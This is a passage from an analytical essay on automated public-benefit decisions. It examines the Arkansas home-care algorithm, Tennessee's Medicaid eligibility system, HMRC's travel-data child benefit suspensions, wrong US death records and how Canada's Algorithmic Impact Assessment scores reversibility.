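The software supplier had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes. Fries later reported that this had disadvantaged about 19% of people in the programme, or roughly 1,500 if it served 8,000. He did not consider it an error, because New York used the same version and he thought the choice between the two versions was marginal. But Arkansas had not knowingly made that choice. The supplier accepted responsibility for a second fault, miscoding cerebral palsy. The Markup (2020) reported that the two faults together reduced hundreds of people's care hours.

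The lawyers also found rules that gave odd results even when coded correctly. One assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. For some people, scoring three instead of four on a single question meant losing dozens of hours of care a month.

Individual appeals had exposed none of this. De Liban said that of 196 people who appealed in one period, nine won, most of them Legal Aid clients who argued procedural points. Someone who appealed could argue that the nurse had written down a wrong answer, but had no reason to suspect that the program failed to account for diabetes. As in the Netherlands, the faulty system looked accurate because most appeals failed.

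Finding the mistake in Jacobs's file took a lot of legal work. Legal Aid asked for $151,560 in fees for the federal case and received half, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. The department could have found the mistake for much less money. It had used the same questionnaire since 2013 to decide who qualified for care, so it already had answers from many people whose hours nurses had set. Before January 2016, it could have done a trial run on these old files, like the one that could have exposed Robodebt's averaging, and Fries could have sorted a few dozen of the cases by hand. De Liban found that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be, as Axios reported in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026).

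### Court orders and replacement systems

Legal Aid won most of its cases, but the victories protected few people at first and the state repeatedly found a way to continue.

| Date | Event | Effect on care |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | A federal judge declines to halt the assessment tool or the programme | The department keeps using the algorithm |
| November 2016 | The same judge rules that the notice Jacobs received was inadequate | The department has to explain cuts better |
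| February 2017 | A state judge temporarily bars new cuts | The order covers only the seven people who sued |
| May 2018 | The state judge bars the algorithm for everyone | The department obtains an emergency rule the same week |
| January 2019 | The department introduces a different assessment | Many people lose all their care |
| December 2022 | A federal appeal court lets a lawsuit over the new system proceed | The state settles |

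These cases mostly concerned procedure. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), decided that November by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, Jacobs won her claim about notice but lost her claim that the state had no clear standards for setting hours. The department then improved its notices and went on using the algorithm. It cut the hours of Tammy Dobbs, another woman with cerebral palsy, from 56 to 32, restored them after the federal ruling, and cut them again once it had changed its notices. It restored them a second time while she was appealing.

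The state case was about how the department had adopted the rule. The department's official public notice had never mentioned the algorithm, and it had written to recipients that they would "continue to receive the same services". The first order in that case protected seven people, and the department's appeal then delayed the case for nine months. Nobody else had a court order protecting their hours until May 2018, more than two years after the cuts began. The department immediately proposed an emergency rule, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The judge later lifted the ban because the department had adopted a new rule, as the Supreme Court of Arkansas noted in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

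By then the state had moved to another algorithm. A nurse employed by the contractor Optum asked the questions, and software used the answers to decide whether the person qualified at all. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that an official had told legislators anyone eligible before the change would still be eligible afterwards. But the new system found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by their lawyers.

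### Appeals that did not stop the cuts

Under Medicaid's rule of payment pending appeal, anyone who appealed within ten days of the notice should have kept their care during the appeal. Three people sued, alleging that their care had stopped or shrunk anyway. *Elder v. Putnam* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, sets out their claims, which were never tested at trial.

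Ginger Elder appealed before the state sent her formal notice, but she still lost all her care, about 30 hours a week, for two months. Jacqueline Dearmore ticked a box on the appeal form asking to keep her care until the hearing. The state still cut it from 143 hours a month to 103, and restored it three months later, after she had sued. Benjamin Taylor ticked the same box and wrote on the form that all services must remain as they were, but he lost about 50 hours a month for nearly three months.

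The claimants blamed how the state had set up its software, which ended or reduced care by the tenth day after the notice unless staff intervened. To keep the care going, staff in several offices had to complete paperwork and enter information by hand, which took at least three working days. For almost two years, the division running the programme assigned nobody to check which appeals had arrived on time. According to the lawsuit, about 30 people appealed on time and still lost care.

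If these allegations are right, the legal protection failed because the software cut care by default. The state could have programmed it to keep paying for care once anyone recorded an appeal, and to stop only with an official's approval. Then a lost form or an absent clerk would have cost the state some money instead of leaving a disabled person without help.

The state agreed to pay the claimants almost $500,000 and to fix the appeals process. People who wrongly lose Medicaid seldom get a settlement like this. Under *Edelman*, federal courts generally can't order a state to pay for its past mistakes, and officials are often immune. The Arkansas claimants sued officials personally, and the courts refused to dismiss the case. In 2025 the same appeal court rejected a Nebraska woman's claim over a past termination notice because she had not alleged a continuing violation, according to ElderLawAnswers'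 *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim*.

### Why missed care differs from missed money

Louella Jones, one of the seven who sued in state court, has cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis and a heart condition. In 2016 the department cut her care from 40 hours a week to 19 for about four months. She testified that she could not afford more help and had no family or friends nearby. She had to stay in urine-soaked clothing, which irritated her skin. She was more afraid of falling, and she went without food because she could not prepare meals.

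The other six described similar experiences in sworn statements, saying they had missed exercises and treatments, gone unwashed and become more isolated. Some had missed being turned, which helps prevent pressure sores in people who cannot move. They said their medical conditions had worsened as a direct result. The Supreme Court of Arkansas accepted this as enough evidence of irreparable harm to justify a temporary order. The state had not yet had a chance to dispute the medical claims at a full trial, but it is hard to see how someone who cannot cook or dress could lose half her help without such consequences.

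Jones lost roughly 360 hours of care. If the state had withheld money from her instead, it could have repaid it with interest and undone part of the harm. It could have given her 360 extra hours of care in the autumn, but she would have had little use for most of them. A carer can catch up on some tasks, such as cleaning the kitchen or shopping, but extra meals in October don't make up for meals missed in June, and turning a patient more often later does not heal a sore that has already formed.

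Ledgerwood's case is different because his parents provided the care. If his mother kept working all 56 hours while the state paid for only 32, much of the family's loss was wages, which back pay could restore, but only if they could afford to wait for it. If the cut had forced her to take another job, he would have lost the care itself and perhaps his home. Back pay could therefore repair a 24-hour cut in some households but not in others, and the algorithm did not distinguish between them.

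After the cerebral palsy fault was discovered, some Arkansas officials considered compensation in internal emails. They first suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to object. One then wrote that compensating people felt "like the right thing to do". Money would help those who had paid for extra carers or needed medical treatment because of the cut, but for the rest it would only be a substitute for care they should have had.

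Preventing the harm would have been fairly cheap in any one case. At the $18 an hour Arkansas was paying for a similar service, continuing Jones's full hours for four months would have cost about $6,500. The cost across some 4,000 people would have been much higher, and the state might not have recovered it from those whose cuts were correct. Still, an agency knows how much money it risks by continuing care during a dispute, but nobody can estimate in advance the cost of the injuries that stopping care might cause.

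Waiting also harms this group more than most. Ethel Jacobs had died by July 2017, when the federal court ruled on her lawyers' fees. There is no evidence that the cut contributed to her death, but a remedy that takes years will come too late for some people in a programme for the frail and elderly.

### Lost health cover in Tennessee

Health cover is partly like money and partly like care. A state that wrongly ends someone's Medicaid can reinstate it from the day it stopped and pay for treatment the person received in the meantime, but it cannot supply the treatment they did not seek because they had no cover. If a man broke his wrist while uninsured, the state can pay the hospital bill a year later, but it cannot undo a year's delay in having a lump examined.

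Tennessee's Medicaid programme, TennCare, covers about 1.7 million people. In March 2019 it introduced a computer system called TEDS to decide who was eligible. Thirty-five children and adults who had lost their cover sued the following year. WKMS (2024) reported that they alleged flaws in the process had caused around 250,000 children to lose cover. This figure does not show how many of them were still eligible.

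In August 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee ruled largely in the claimants' favour. *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024) found that TennCare had broken Medicaid law, the Constitution and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The claimants won ten of the fifteen issues at least in part. Because of programming errors and design defects, TEDS had not consistently checked every category under which a person might qualify.

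Suppose a woman has been disabled since childhood. She receives Supplemental Security Income, a federal payment for disabled people with little money, which automatically entitles her to Medicaid. When her father dies, she starts getting a larger Social Security payment based on his work record, and this ends her Supplemental Security Income. Federal law protects her Medicaid by requiring the state to ignore the Social Security payment, but software that does not check for this category will treat her income as too high. The court found that errors of this general type were widespread when TEDS began, according to the National Health Law Program's *AMC Case Explainer* (2024).

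TennCare's letters made these errors harder to correct. They misleadingly stated that TennCare had considered every basis for eligibility, and they cited a 95-page set of regulations to justify the decision. They did not mention that people removed for failing to send documents had 90 days to send them and be reconsidered. TennCare also refused hearings to people it thought had not raised a "valid factual dispute", which the court held unlawful. The woman in the example might have had no factual dispute to raise, since every figure in her file was correct and the software had skipped a rule.

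The programming errors were only part of the problem. Officials had written both the letters and the policy on hearings, and the judge wrote that TennCare "sat on its hands for months" before fixing faults it knew about. He added that people should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get health cover they are entitled to.

The ruling did not itself restore anyone's cover. The judge ordered mediation and left the remedy for later, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families in *Federal Judge in Tennessee Sides with Individuals Terminated from Medicaid* (2024). It is unclear what the mediation has produced. The claimants had asked for future cover until TennCare could properly reassess them and, following *Quern v. Jordan*, for letters telling people how to apply to the state for past benefits. They did not ask for damages.

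Even if every former enrollee received such a letter, it would most help people with unpaid medical bills. Those who avoided doctors because they had no coverage would have little to claim, although some of them may have suffered the most. A state that measured the harm by adding up the bills it later paid would not count what happened to them.

### Automated checks for the new work requirements

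States will soon make many more of these decisions. A federal law requires many adults on Medicaid to show that they work, volunteer or study for at least 80 hours a month, or that they are exempt, for example because of pregnancy or disability. Arkansas plans to apply the rule to nearly 212,000 people aged 19 to 64, starting by 1 January 2027, according to Open Minds' *Arkansas Medicaid Waiver Renewal Request Would Reinstate Work Requirements*. The state will also have to renew their eligibility every six months instead of once a year (AFMC slides, 2025).

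Axios reported in June 2026 that states were using AI for some of the extra checks that government workers would otherwise do. It is less clear which results will take effect without an official reviewing them. If the software wrongly finds enough working hours in payroll records and renews someone's cover, it does little harm. The greater danger is that it wrongly finds too few. A woman who works 45 hours a month for one employer and 40 for another meets the 80-hour requirement, but if the second employer's records are missing, she appears to be 35 hours short. Axios noted that even small mismatches, such as different income figures on two applications, can cause eligible people to lose their place in benefit programmes.

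Nobody yet knows how often the new checks will wrongly remove people. If Arkansas checked 212,000 people twice a year and wrongly ended cover in an assumed 1% of cases, more than 4,000 people a year would lose it. Existing systems give particular reason to worry about exemptions. KFF Health News found in *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* that Michigan's eligibility system had wrongly refused disabled people cover or moved them to more limited benefits. The consulting firm Deloitte runs that system and has contracts to build or run benefit systems in at least 25 states. Software that overlooks a disability when deciding on cover could make the same mistake when deciding who is exempt from having to work.

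Continuing payment during an appeal should protect existing enrollees who appeal in time, but not new applicants. This protection depends largely on whether the computer system can carry out the rule. Arkansas's home care system allegedly could not do so unless several offices typed in instructions. A state can check its own system before January by entering a test appeal nine days after a termination notice and seeing whether coverage is still active on day eleven.

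## Payments stopped because of wrong records

In 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, suspended child benefit for about 23,800 families because travel records suggested they had emigrated. About 14,400 of them turned out to be eligible. The payments were small and HMRC restored most of them within a few months, so the harm was milder than in Arkansas or Australia. But the mistakes came from another department's travel records, and restoring a family's payment did not correct those records.

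### How a holiday could look like emigration

At 2026–27 rates, child benefit is worth £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. Parents generally have to live in the UK to get it. HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so it can go on paying for years after the family moves abroad. To find such families, it arranged to use the passenger details that airlines send to the Home Office before a flight. HMRC's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) and the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the public spending watchdog, describe the main steps:

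1. HMRC sends the Home Office the names, birth dates, addresses and National Insurance numbers of people who receive child benefit.
2. The Home Office looks for these people in its records of journeys out of and into the UK.
3. It sends back details of anyone who appears to have left and not returned within 12 weeks.
4. HMRC removes some cases, such as people who have died and government employees posted abroad.
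5. HMRC opens an enquiry into the rest. In 2025 it suspended the payment immediately and wrote to ask for proof that the person lived in the UK.

The third step treats a missing return record as a sign of a long absence, but a record can be missing for other reasons. Suppose a couple fly from Belfast to Spain on 5 July, fly back to Dublin on 19 July and drive home across the border. The Home Office has a record of their departure but none of their return. By 27 September they appear to have been abroad for 12 weeks, though they have been home for ten. People who flew out and came back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel had the same problem, because the match used only flight records.

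The passenger data also include people who never boarded. One woman lost her benefit over a trip to Norway for a wedding that was cancelled, and another had missed her flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis, according to The Detail's *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted*. HMRC told Tina Pearson, a single parent in East Yorkshire, that she had moved to Spain, although she had never been there and had no passport. She thought the letter was a scam and ignored it until her payment did not arrive.

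The OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes the system as AI-driven. The National Audit Office describes data matching and does not mention machine learning. HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, opened enquiries and suspended payments. But its policy was to suspend payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, which left staff little to decide.

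### What HMRC knew before it expanded the scheme

HMRC tested the method in 2024 on 200,000 randomly chosen recipients. The Home Office had advised that travel data alone could not show where someone lived. Experienced staff therefore first searched HMRC's payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE), for signs that the person was still working in the UK. In the main rollout, which began in August 2025, HMRC left this check until the end of the enquiry. The National Audit Office gives these results, with the rollout figures as they stood in April 2026:

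| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527, before any suspension | 5,327, after suspension |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Suspended, then found eligible | 1,411 (39%) | 14,156 (59%) |
| Suspended, then found ineligible | 2,245 (61%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The pilot's error rate was therefore 39% among suspended payments, or 46% among all the matches HMRC investigated. HMRC still had grounds to call the pilot a success, because only about half of its other child benefit enquiries found fraud or error. HMRC also forecast that the full scheme would save £14 for every £1 it cost, while the Treasury usually expects at least £3.

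HMRC could have used the same results to estimate how many eligible families would have their payments suspended. It planned to find about 75,000 ineligible claims over five years. At the pilot's rate, it would also have stopped payments to about 47,000 eligible families.

Internal documents nevertheless described the risk of wrongly flagging families as "remote" and "tolerable", and the severity of the harm as "minimal", according to The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk 'remote' before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*. A separate equality assessment estimated that the scheme would affect less than 1% of recipients and that eligible families would face only a small administrative burden. The 1% estimate was reasonable, but it was the risk to a recipient picked at random. Before stopping a payment, an official needs to know how often flagged people are eligible, which in the pilot was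 about two in five.

HMRC then made three changes that increased the risk or the burden on families. One was to drop the early payroll check. Tomlinson (2025) said in *Child Benefit*, a minister's answer to parliament, that this was to streamline the process. HMRC told the auditors that the experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and that it thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them.

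It also began sending an untested 14-page form with more than 70 questions to people who had travelled to most European countries. Finally, the Home Office searched five years of journeys instead of one. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun. A parent could therefore come under suspicion over a trip taken before the child was born.

Staff had agreed the first two changes at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was responsible for the whole scheme, and nobody formally assessed how the changes would affect claimants. The law allowed HMRC to suspend a payment when eligibility was in doubt, but HMRC chose to do so before hearing from the family. That choice, and the decision to drop the payroll check, caused more of the harm than the matching software did.

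### How long the payments took to return

HMRC opened only a few hundred enquiries a week until mid-September. It monitored how much fraud it found but had no targets for how it treated claimants, and complaints about child benefit as a whole did not rise. Phone calls from people in the scheme were a better warning. HMRC handled 132 in the week beginning 15 September and 2,156 in the week beginning 13 October. It realised at about that time that something was wrong, but opened another 5,240 enquiries the following week, the most in any week. It stopped opening enquiries at the end of October.

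Staff then ran a simpler payroll check on every open case. According to UK Parliament's *Child Benefit*, they finished on 14 November and restored 5,327 payments with arrears, without these families having to do anything. Other people could confirm over the phone that they lived in the UK. Of the cases in which it found the family eligible, HMRC had settled 76% by mid-November and 93% by the end of December.

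HMRC could not tell the auditors how long reinstatement took on average. Pearson's payments resumed a week after she contacted HMRC. If HMRC suspended a family's payments in early August and cleared the family only through the November payroll check, the family would have waited more than three months.

HMRC's chief executive told parliament's Treasury committee in September that, by 27 July, HMRC had found about 14,400 families eligible and 9,300 ineligible, with about 100 cases still open (Marks, 2026). The match was least accurate in Northern Ireland, where 744 of 826 people were eligible.

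Both national totals are uncertain. HMRC did not ask for documents from people who confirmed their residence by phone, so it may have restored payments to some who had emigrated. It also ended payments to people who did not reply. Its count of ineligible families rose from 1,000 in December to 9,600 in February, after the extended deadline for replies should have passed for most people. Many of those families may not have replied. Most of the families who did not reply had presumably moved abroad, but some may have been put off by the form or, like Pearson, mistaken the letter for a scam.

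Even counting the cases was difficult. A minister told parliament that HMRC had confirmed 14,994 people as eligible by 30 November, but the table Marks later supplied gives 10,800 for that month.

By April 2026 HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, or about £63 each. HMRC cited the low total when the auditors asked about claimants' experience. But people had to ask for compensation and show financial loss or distress, so the total is a poor measure of how many went short of money in October.

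### The case for matching records

HMRC estimates that it loses £270 million a year to fraud and error in child benefit, about 2% of what it spends on the benefit, and unreported moves abroad are one of the main causes. Matching let HMRC limit its questions to less than 2% of recipients. Asking all 6.9 million families to prove every year that they live in the UK would burden far more people, and some eligible families would lose their benefit because they missed the letter.

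The first rollout also found some 9,000 ineligible claims, and HMRC values the savings from stopping them at about £60 million. Most of this is probably money it expects not to pay in future rather than money it has recovered, because its forecast for the scheme assumed that each wrong payment would otherwise have continued for two and a half years. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, but the method is still useful for finding ineligible claims. Australia's income averaging, by contrast, could not lawfully establish a debt on its own.

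HMRC could have made nearly all of these savings without stopping anyone's payments first. Paying 9,300 ineligible families for another four weeks while it waited for their replies would have cost about £1 million if each had one child, or £1.7 million if each had two. That is less than 3% of the estimated savings, and HMRC could have tried to recover it.

HMRC adopted this safeguard when it restarted the scheme in March 2026. Families now have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends payment, and a further month before it makes a final decision. Staff check payroll records first. The match includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys. HMRC leaves out people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland and children born after the trip. It has also shortened the forms and lets people send evidence online.

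By late July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding nearly half of those families ineligible. The rate may change as HMRC closes the slower cases. If it holds, the match is still wrong about half the time, but an eligible family that replies on time now spends an evening finding bank statements and tickets and keeps its payments. HMRC expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million it first forecast, but has not said how much of the reduction comes from the safeguards.

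### Living people recorded as dead

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) records deaths so that it can stop paying benefits. It shares those records with other organisations, partly through a database called the Death Master File, which includes some people who are still alive.

The SSA receives more than three million death reports a year, according to InvestmentNews' *Social Security Administration sets record straight on dead people getting benefits* (2025). The agency says less than a third of 1% are wrong, CBS News reported, which would be at most roughly 10,000 people a year. The Social Security Advisory Board, an independent federal body, puts the figure at about 8,000. Smithsonian Magazine's *About 12,200 People Are Erroneously Declared Dead Every Year* cites an earlier audit that found about 12,200 a year between 2007 and 2010. The error rate is far lower than in HMRC's travel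 matching, but each error can do much more damage.

Suppose a funeral director reporting a man's death gets one digit of his Social Security number wrong and enters a living woman's number. A 2008 audit, quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Wrongly Declared Dead* (2025), found that the Social Security Administration treated death reports from funeral homes, relatives and friends as verified and added them to its death records immediately. Once the woman is recorded as dead, her benefits stop. Other federal agencies, banks, credit bureaus and companies that check identities then receive the entry, and each decides what to do about it.

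People may first learn of a wrong record from an organisation that had no part in the mistake. Mark Pinney found out when a grocery shop refused his bank card, according to Senior Voice Alaska's *Reports of your death may be premature* (2014). His bank had closed his account and told him he could do nothing until he proved he was alive. Scripps Howard News Service's *Grave Mistakes in SSA Bring Problems* reported that Judy Rivers, a 58-year-old in Alabama, was still looking for work and hated giving out her Social Security number because she knew what would follow.

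The person contacts a local Social Security office to correct the entry. The SSA amends its own record and can provide a letter confirming the error, according to an agency statement quoted by socsecnews (2025), a blog about Social Security. The person can then show the letter to banks, employers and other agencies, but first has to work out which of them have the false entry. Organisations that use the file must agree to rules intended to protect living people from such errors, but the Social Security Advisory Board says not all of them comply.

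The SSA has a good reason to record deaths quickly, since it would otherwise keep paying people who have died. It also fails to record some deaths. According to Government Executive's *How Many 112-Year-Olds Are Still Living, According to SSA?* (2015), auditors found about 6.5 million people aged about 112 or older still listed as living in the file, when only about 35 people in the world were thought to be that old. A missing date of death does not mean that anyone is collecting benefits, though a fraudster could exploit it.

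In 2025 false claims about payments to dead people led to an effort to add millions of names to the file. City Desk's *When government thinks you're dead, it upends lives* (2025) reported warnings from current and former officials that this would increase the chance of listing living people. An agency cleaning up old records should worry more about adding a false death date than about leaving one out, because a false date can leave a living person without an income or a bank account, while a missing date on a record that nobody uses does little harm.

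### Why errors outlast their correction

Mrs Tate knew something was wrong because her housing benefit stopped. Someone with a false entry in a database may notice nothing until an organisation acts on it, and perhaps not even then. Most people on the Dutch fraud blacklist did not know they were on it, and an employer who rejects an applicant after a failed identity check may never explain why.

Copies of a wrong record can stay wrong after the original is corrected. Suppose the SSA wrongly records a woman's death on 1 May and corrects it on 20 May. A credit bureau copies the entry on 3 May, and a company that screens tenants copies the bureau's record a week later. In June she applies for a flat, and the landlord turns her down because the screening company still lists her as dead. She could show the SSA's letter to her bank and the credit bureau and still lose the flat, because she has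 never heard of the screening company.

A wrong entry may persist even when the organisations that copied it are diligent about corrections. If 20 organisations have copied the entry, and each independently has a 95% chance of applying a correction, the chance that all of them apply it is only 36%.

The British travel data carry a similar risk. HMRC restored Pearson's payments, but this did not remove the supposed trip to Spain from the Home Office's records. The two departments' agreement requires them to notify each other of errors they find, though it is not legally binding. Marks wrote that HMRC was considering searching a longer period for absences, with steps to prevent it from investigating people again over the same risk. The Department for Work and Pensions is also considering using the travel data for its own benefits. If it does, it could question Pearson about the same trip unless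 someone corrects the original entry.

### Repairing copies and later decisions

Before agencies start sharing data, they can design their databases so that mistakes can be corrected. A useful record includes its source, the date of the event and the date the agency learned of it. If an entry reads "airline passenger list received on 5 July, boarding not confirmed" instead of "Left the UK on 5 July", an official can see that the departure needs checking before acting on it. When staff find an error, they should mark the old entry as withdrawn and add a new one instead of overwriting it. They can then identify every decision made while the false entry was in use.

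To correct one person's record, the agency also needs a list of exactly who received it and when. Britain has a public register of some data-sharing arrangements. One entry, the Digital Economy Act register's *HMRC ‘Customer Abroad’* (2025), gives the arrangement's purpose, dates and retention period. This helps outsiders learn that the departments exchange data, but it doesn't show who received a particular person's record. The list is easier to keep when recipients cannot pass data on freely. The Home Office must get HMRC's permission before giving HMRC's data to anyone else.

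Privacy rules can complicate this record-keeping. The Home Office must destroy the child benefit data it receives within three months. But if an agency also deletes its log of matches, it may be unable to find the people affected by a fault discovered a year later. It can keep a small log of record numbers, dates and recipients without keeping everyone's full details.

With that list, the agency can send each recipient a correction notice. The notice should identify the false entry, give the replacement and ask the recipient to confirm that it has updated its copy and told anyone it passed the entry to about the correction. Someone has to follow up when no confirmation arrives. The agency should also check the correction before sending it, because a mistaken notice would spread as the original error did.

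Correcting every copy of the false entry doesn't change the decisions that relied on it. The agency can repair those decisions by replaying them, which means running each one again with the corrected record and comparing the results. HMRC did a simple version of this in its November 2025 payroll check, when it reconsidered all the open cases with evidence it had left out the first time and restored payments where the answer changed. A full replay also needs a log of the information and the version of the rules used for each decision.

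When one decision depends on another, the order of corrections matters. If the SSA wrongly records a woman who receives Supplemental Security Income as dead, her payments stop, and the state may then end the Medicaid coverage that came with them. If the state reruns its decision before the SSA restores the payments, it will reach the same wrong answer, because she still appears to have no qualifying benefit. The SSA has to correct its decision first and then tell the state.

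Software can safely restore a payment when a replay shows that the person should have received it, as HMRC did for 5,327 families. If the new result would reduce or end a payment, the agency should treat it as a new decision and give the person notice and time to reply, because the corrected record could be wrong too. A replay can't help when the opportunity has gone. If an employer rejects an applicant because a database lists her as dead, it can correct its file later, but by then it has usually hired someone else.

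## How Canada scores reversibility before automation

HMRC judged the risks of its travel matching in internal documents, so families could not dispute that judgment before their payments stopped. A Canadian federal department must complete a standard questionnaire about possible harm and publish the results before it launches a system that automates decisions. The questionnaire covers how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible.

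This requirement comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019. The Treasury Board is a committee of ministers that sets the government's administrative rules, and the Secretariat is the department that supports it. The questionnaire, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, converts a department's answers into a score that corresponds to one of four impact levels. The level largely determines whether software may decide alone. It may at Levels I and II, but at Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision.

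The descriptions of all four levels mention reversibility. But reversibility is only a small part of the score, so a decision with irreversible effects can be placed at a level whose description refers to reversible effects.

### Which systems need an assessment

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions. It covers systems that use fixed rules or machine learning, whether they make decisions or help officers make them. This includes systems that only show an officer the results of a data match, so a covered department would need an assessment for travel matching like HMRC's. However, the directive doesn't apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays child benefit, because of the law that governs the agency. Systems that departments developed or bought before April 2020 are also exempt until someone significantly modifies them.

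Departments do not have to assess software that only automates a calculation or applies straightforward criteria from a law. The Government of Canada gives the example of a program that limits eligibility to people aged 18 or over because the regulations clearly require it. Exempting such a program avoids unnecessary paperwork, but coding legal criteria can cause serious errors. Tennessee's TEDS system skipped some categories that legally entitled people to health cover, and its developers could have described it as applying criteria from the law. Officials could have called Robodebt's averaging a calculation, although it replaced an officer's judgment about whether there was enough evidence for a debt.

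For systems that do need an assessment, some of its requirements would have helped in earlier cases. Officials have to state whether the project needs new legal authority, and why. In Australia, the advice that Robodebt needed legislation disappeared from the proposal within weeks, which would have been harder if officials had already published that advice. Canadian departments must also consult their lawyers from the concept stage. They complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, repeat it before launch, and update it when the system's functions or scope change. HMRC dropped its early payroll check after the pilot without formally assessing the effect on claimants. Under the Canadian rules, a change like that should have led to a new assessment.

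### What each level requires

The following table uses the 2023 version of the directive. The Secretariat updated it in the summer of 2025, as the advertising trade body IAB Canada noted in its *Policy Summer Reading List*, so some details may have changed. Guidance from May 2026 keeps the four levels and still makes expert review and human involvement depend on them.

| Level | Typical effects of the decision | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
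|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | "reversible and brief" | None | Software may decide alone | None |
| II: moderate impact | "likely reversible and short-term" | At least one expert | Software may decide alone | None |
| III: high impact | "difficult to reverse" and ongoing | At least one expert | A person | Deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV: very high impact | "irreversible and perpetual" | At least two experts | A person | Treasury Board |

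At the lowest level, the department has to publish a general explanation of common results. At higher levels it must also explain the decision individually to anyone it refuses a benefit or service. At every level it must test the data for bias, monitor results and tell people how to challenge a decision.

The step from Level II to Level III matters most for someone in Mrs Tate's position. At Level II, the software could stop her payment overnight, and the department would only have to give her an explanation and a way to challenge the decision. At Level III, an official would have to make the decision before her payment stopped.

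In November 2024, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* proposed changes to these requirements. An assistant deputy minister would have to approve systems at the two lower levels, and staff would be able to override those systems' decisions. Departments would have to record complaints, unexpected effects and overrides, and use these records to correct faults. Ways of challenging a decision would have to be "timely, effective, and easy to access". These changes could reduce detection time considerably. However, the proposal still allowed software to make final decisions at Level II, and overriding a decision afterwards does not prevent the harm it does in the meantime.

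### How the answers become a score

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official guide to the questionnaire, sets out six areas of risk:

| Area | What it covers | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, legal authority, vulnerable groups | 10 | 22 |
| System | What it does, who built it, who is accountable | 9 | 17 |
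| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its results, whether it learns in use | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and other interests, including reversibility and duration | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, quality | 16 | 55 |
| Total | | 65 | 169 |

A project is at Level I if it scores up to 25% of the maximum, Level II if it scores 26% to 50%, Level III if it scores 51% to 75%, and Level IV if it scores 76% or more. If the tool rounds to whole percentages, Level II starts at 44 points, Level III at 86 and Level IV at 128.

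A project gets the maximum score for both impact and decision when officials give the worst possible answers about its effects on people's rights, health and income, and about whether those effects are reversible. These two areas add up to 60 points, or 36% of the total, which puts the project at Level II. To reach Level III, it needs at least 26 more points for things like its data and the way it works. A project with the maximum in the other four areas would score 109 points, or 64%, and reach Level III even if officials expected it to have no effect on anyone.

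Neither project could exist in practice. A system that ends disability payments handles personal information and serves vulnerable people, so it would score points for both. The calculation still shows that severe, irreversible effects aren't enough on their own to require a human decision.

The guide gives a maximum score for each area but not for each question. The 20 impact questions are worth an average of 2.6 points. Even if the questions on reversibility and duration were worth four points each, together they would make up less than 5% of the total. Reversibility can therefore change the level only when a project is close to a boundary.

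Suppose a department wants to use the program that matched Mrs Tate to the wrong wages. Its officials expect any mistake to be easy to reverse, and the project scores 83 points, or 49%. A reviewer points out that tenants could lose their homes, and the corrected answers add three points. That brings the project to 86 points, or 51%, which moves it to Level III, where an official must decide each case. If it had started with 75 points, the same correction would have brought it to only 78, or 46%, and the software could still have stopped payments without an official's decision. The risk of eviction would be the same in both cases, and the difference in scores could come from something unrelated to it, such as the security classification of the data.

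Simple software also tends to score lower because it doesn't learn and its results are easier to explain. This is a reasonable way to measure how hard a system will be to check. But Michigan's fraud findings, Robodebt and the Arkansas home care cuts all came from fixed rules. In each case, a low score for the algorithm would have been accurate and would have offset some of the points for harm.

### The discount for mitigation

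The questionnaire has another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, about how the department will manage the risks. They cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. A department that earns at least 80% of these points (62 or more) can deduct 15% from its risk score.

A project with the maximum score for project, system, decision and impact, and nothing for algorithm or data, would have 99 points, or 59%, which is Level III. The mitigation deduction would lower that to about 84 points, just under 50%, which is Level II. In the matching program example, the reviewer's correction about evictions added three points, while good answers on mitigation would remove 13, taking the project from 86 points to 73, or 43%.

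The guide's statement that carrying out mitigation measures "does not alter the impact level" concerns the measures a project must take because of its level, such as expert review. A department can't move from Level III to Level II by having the review that Level III requires. It has to complete a new assessment. The measures it reports in the questionnaire are different because they reduce what the tool calls the current score.

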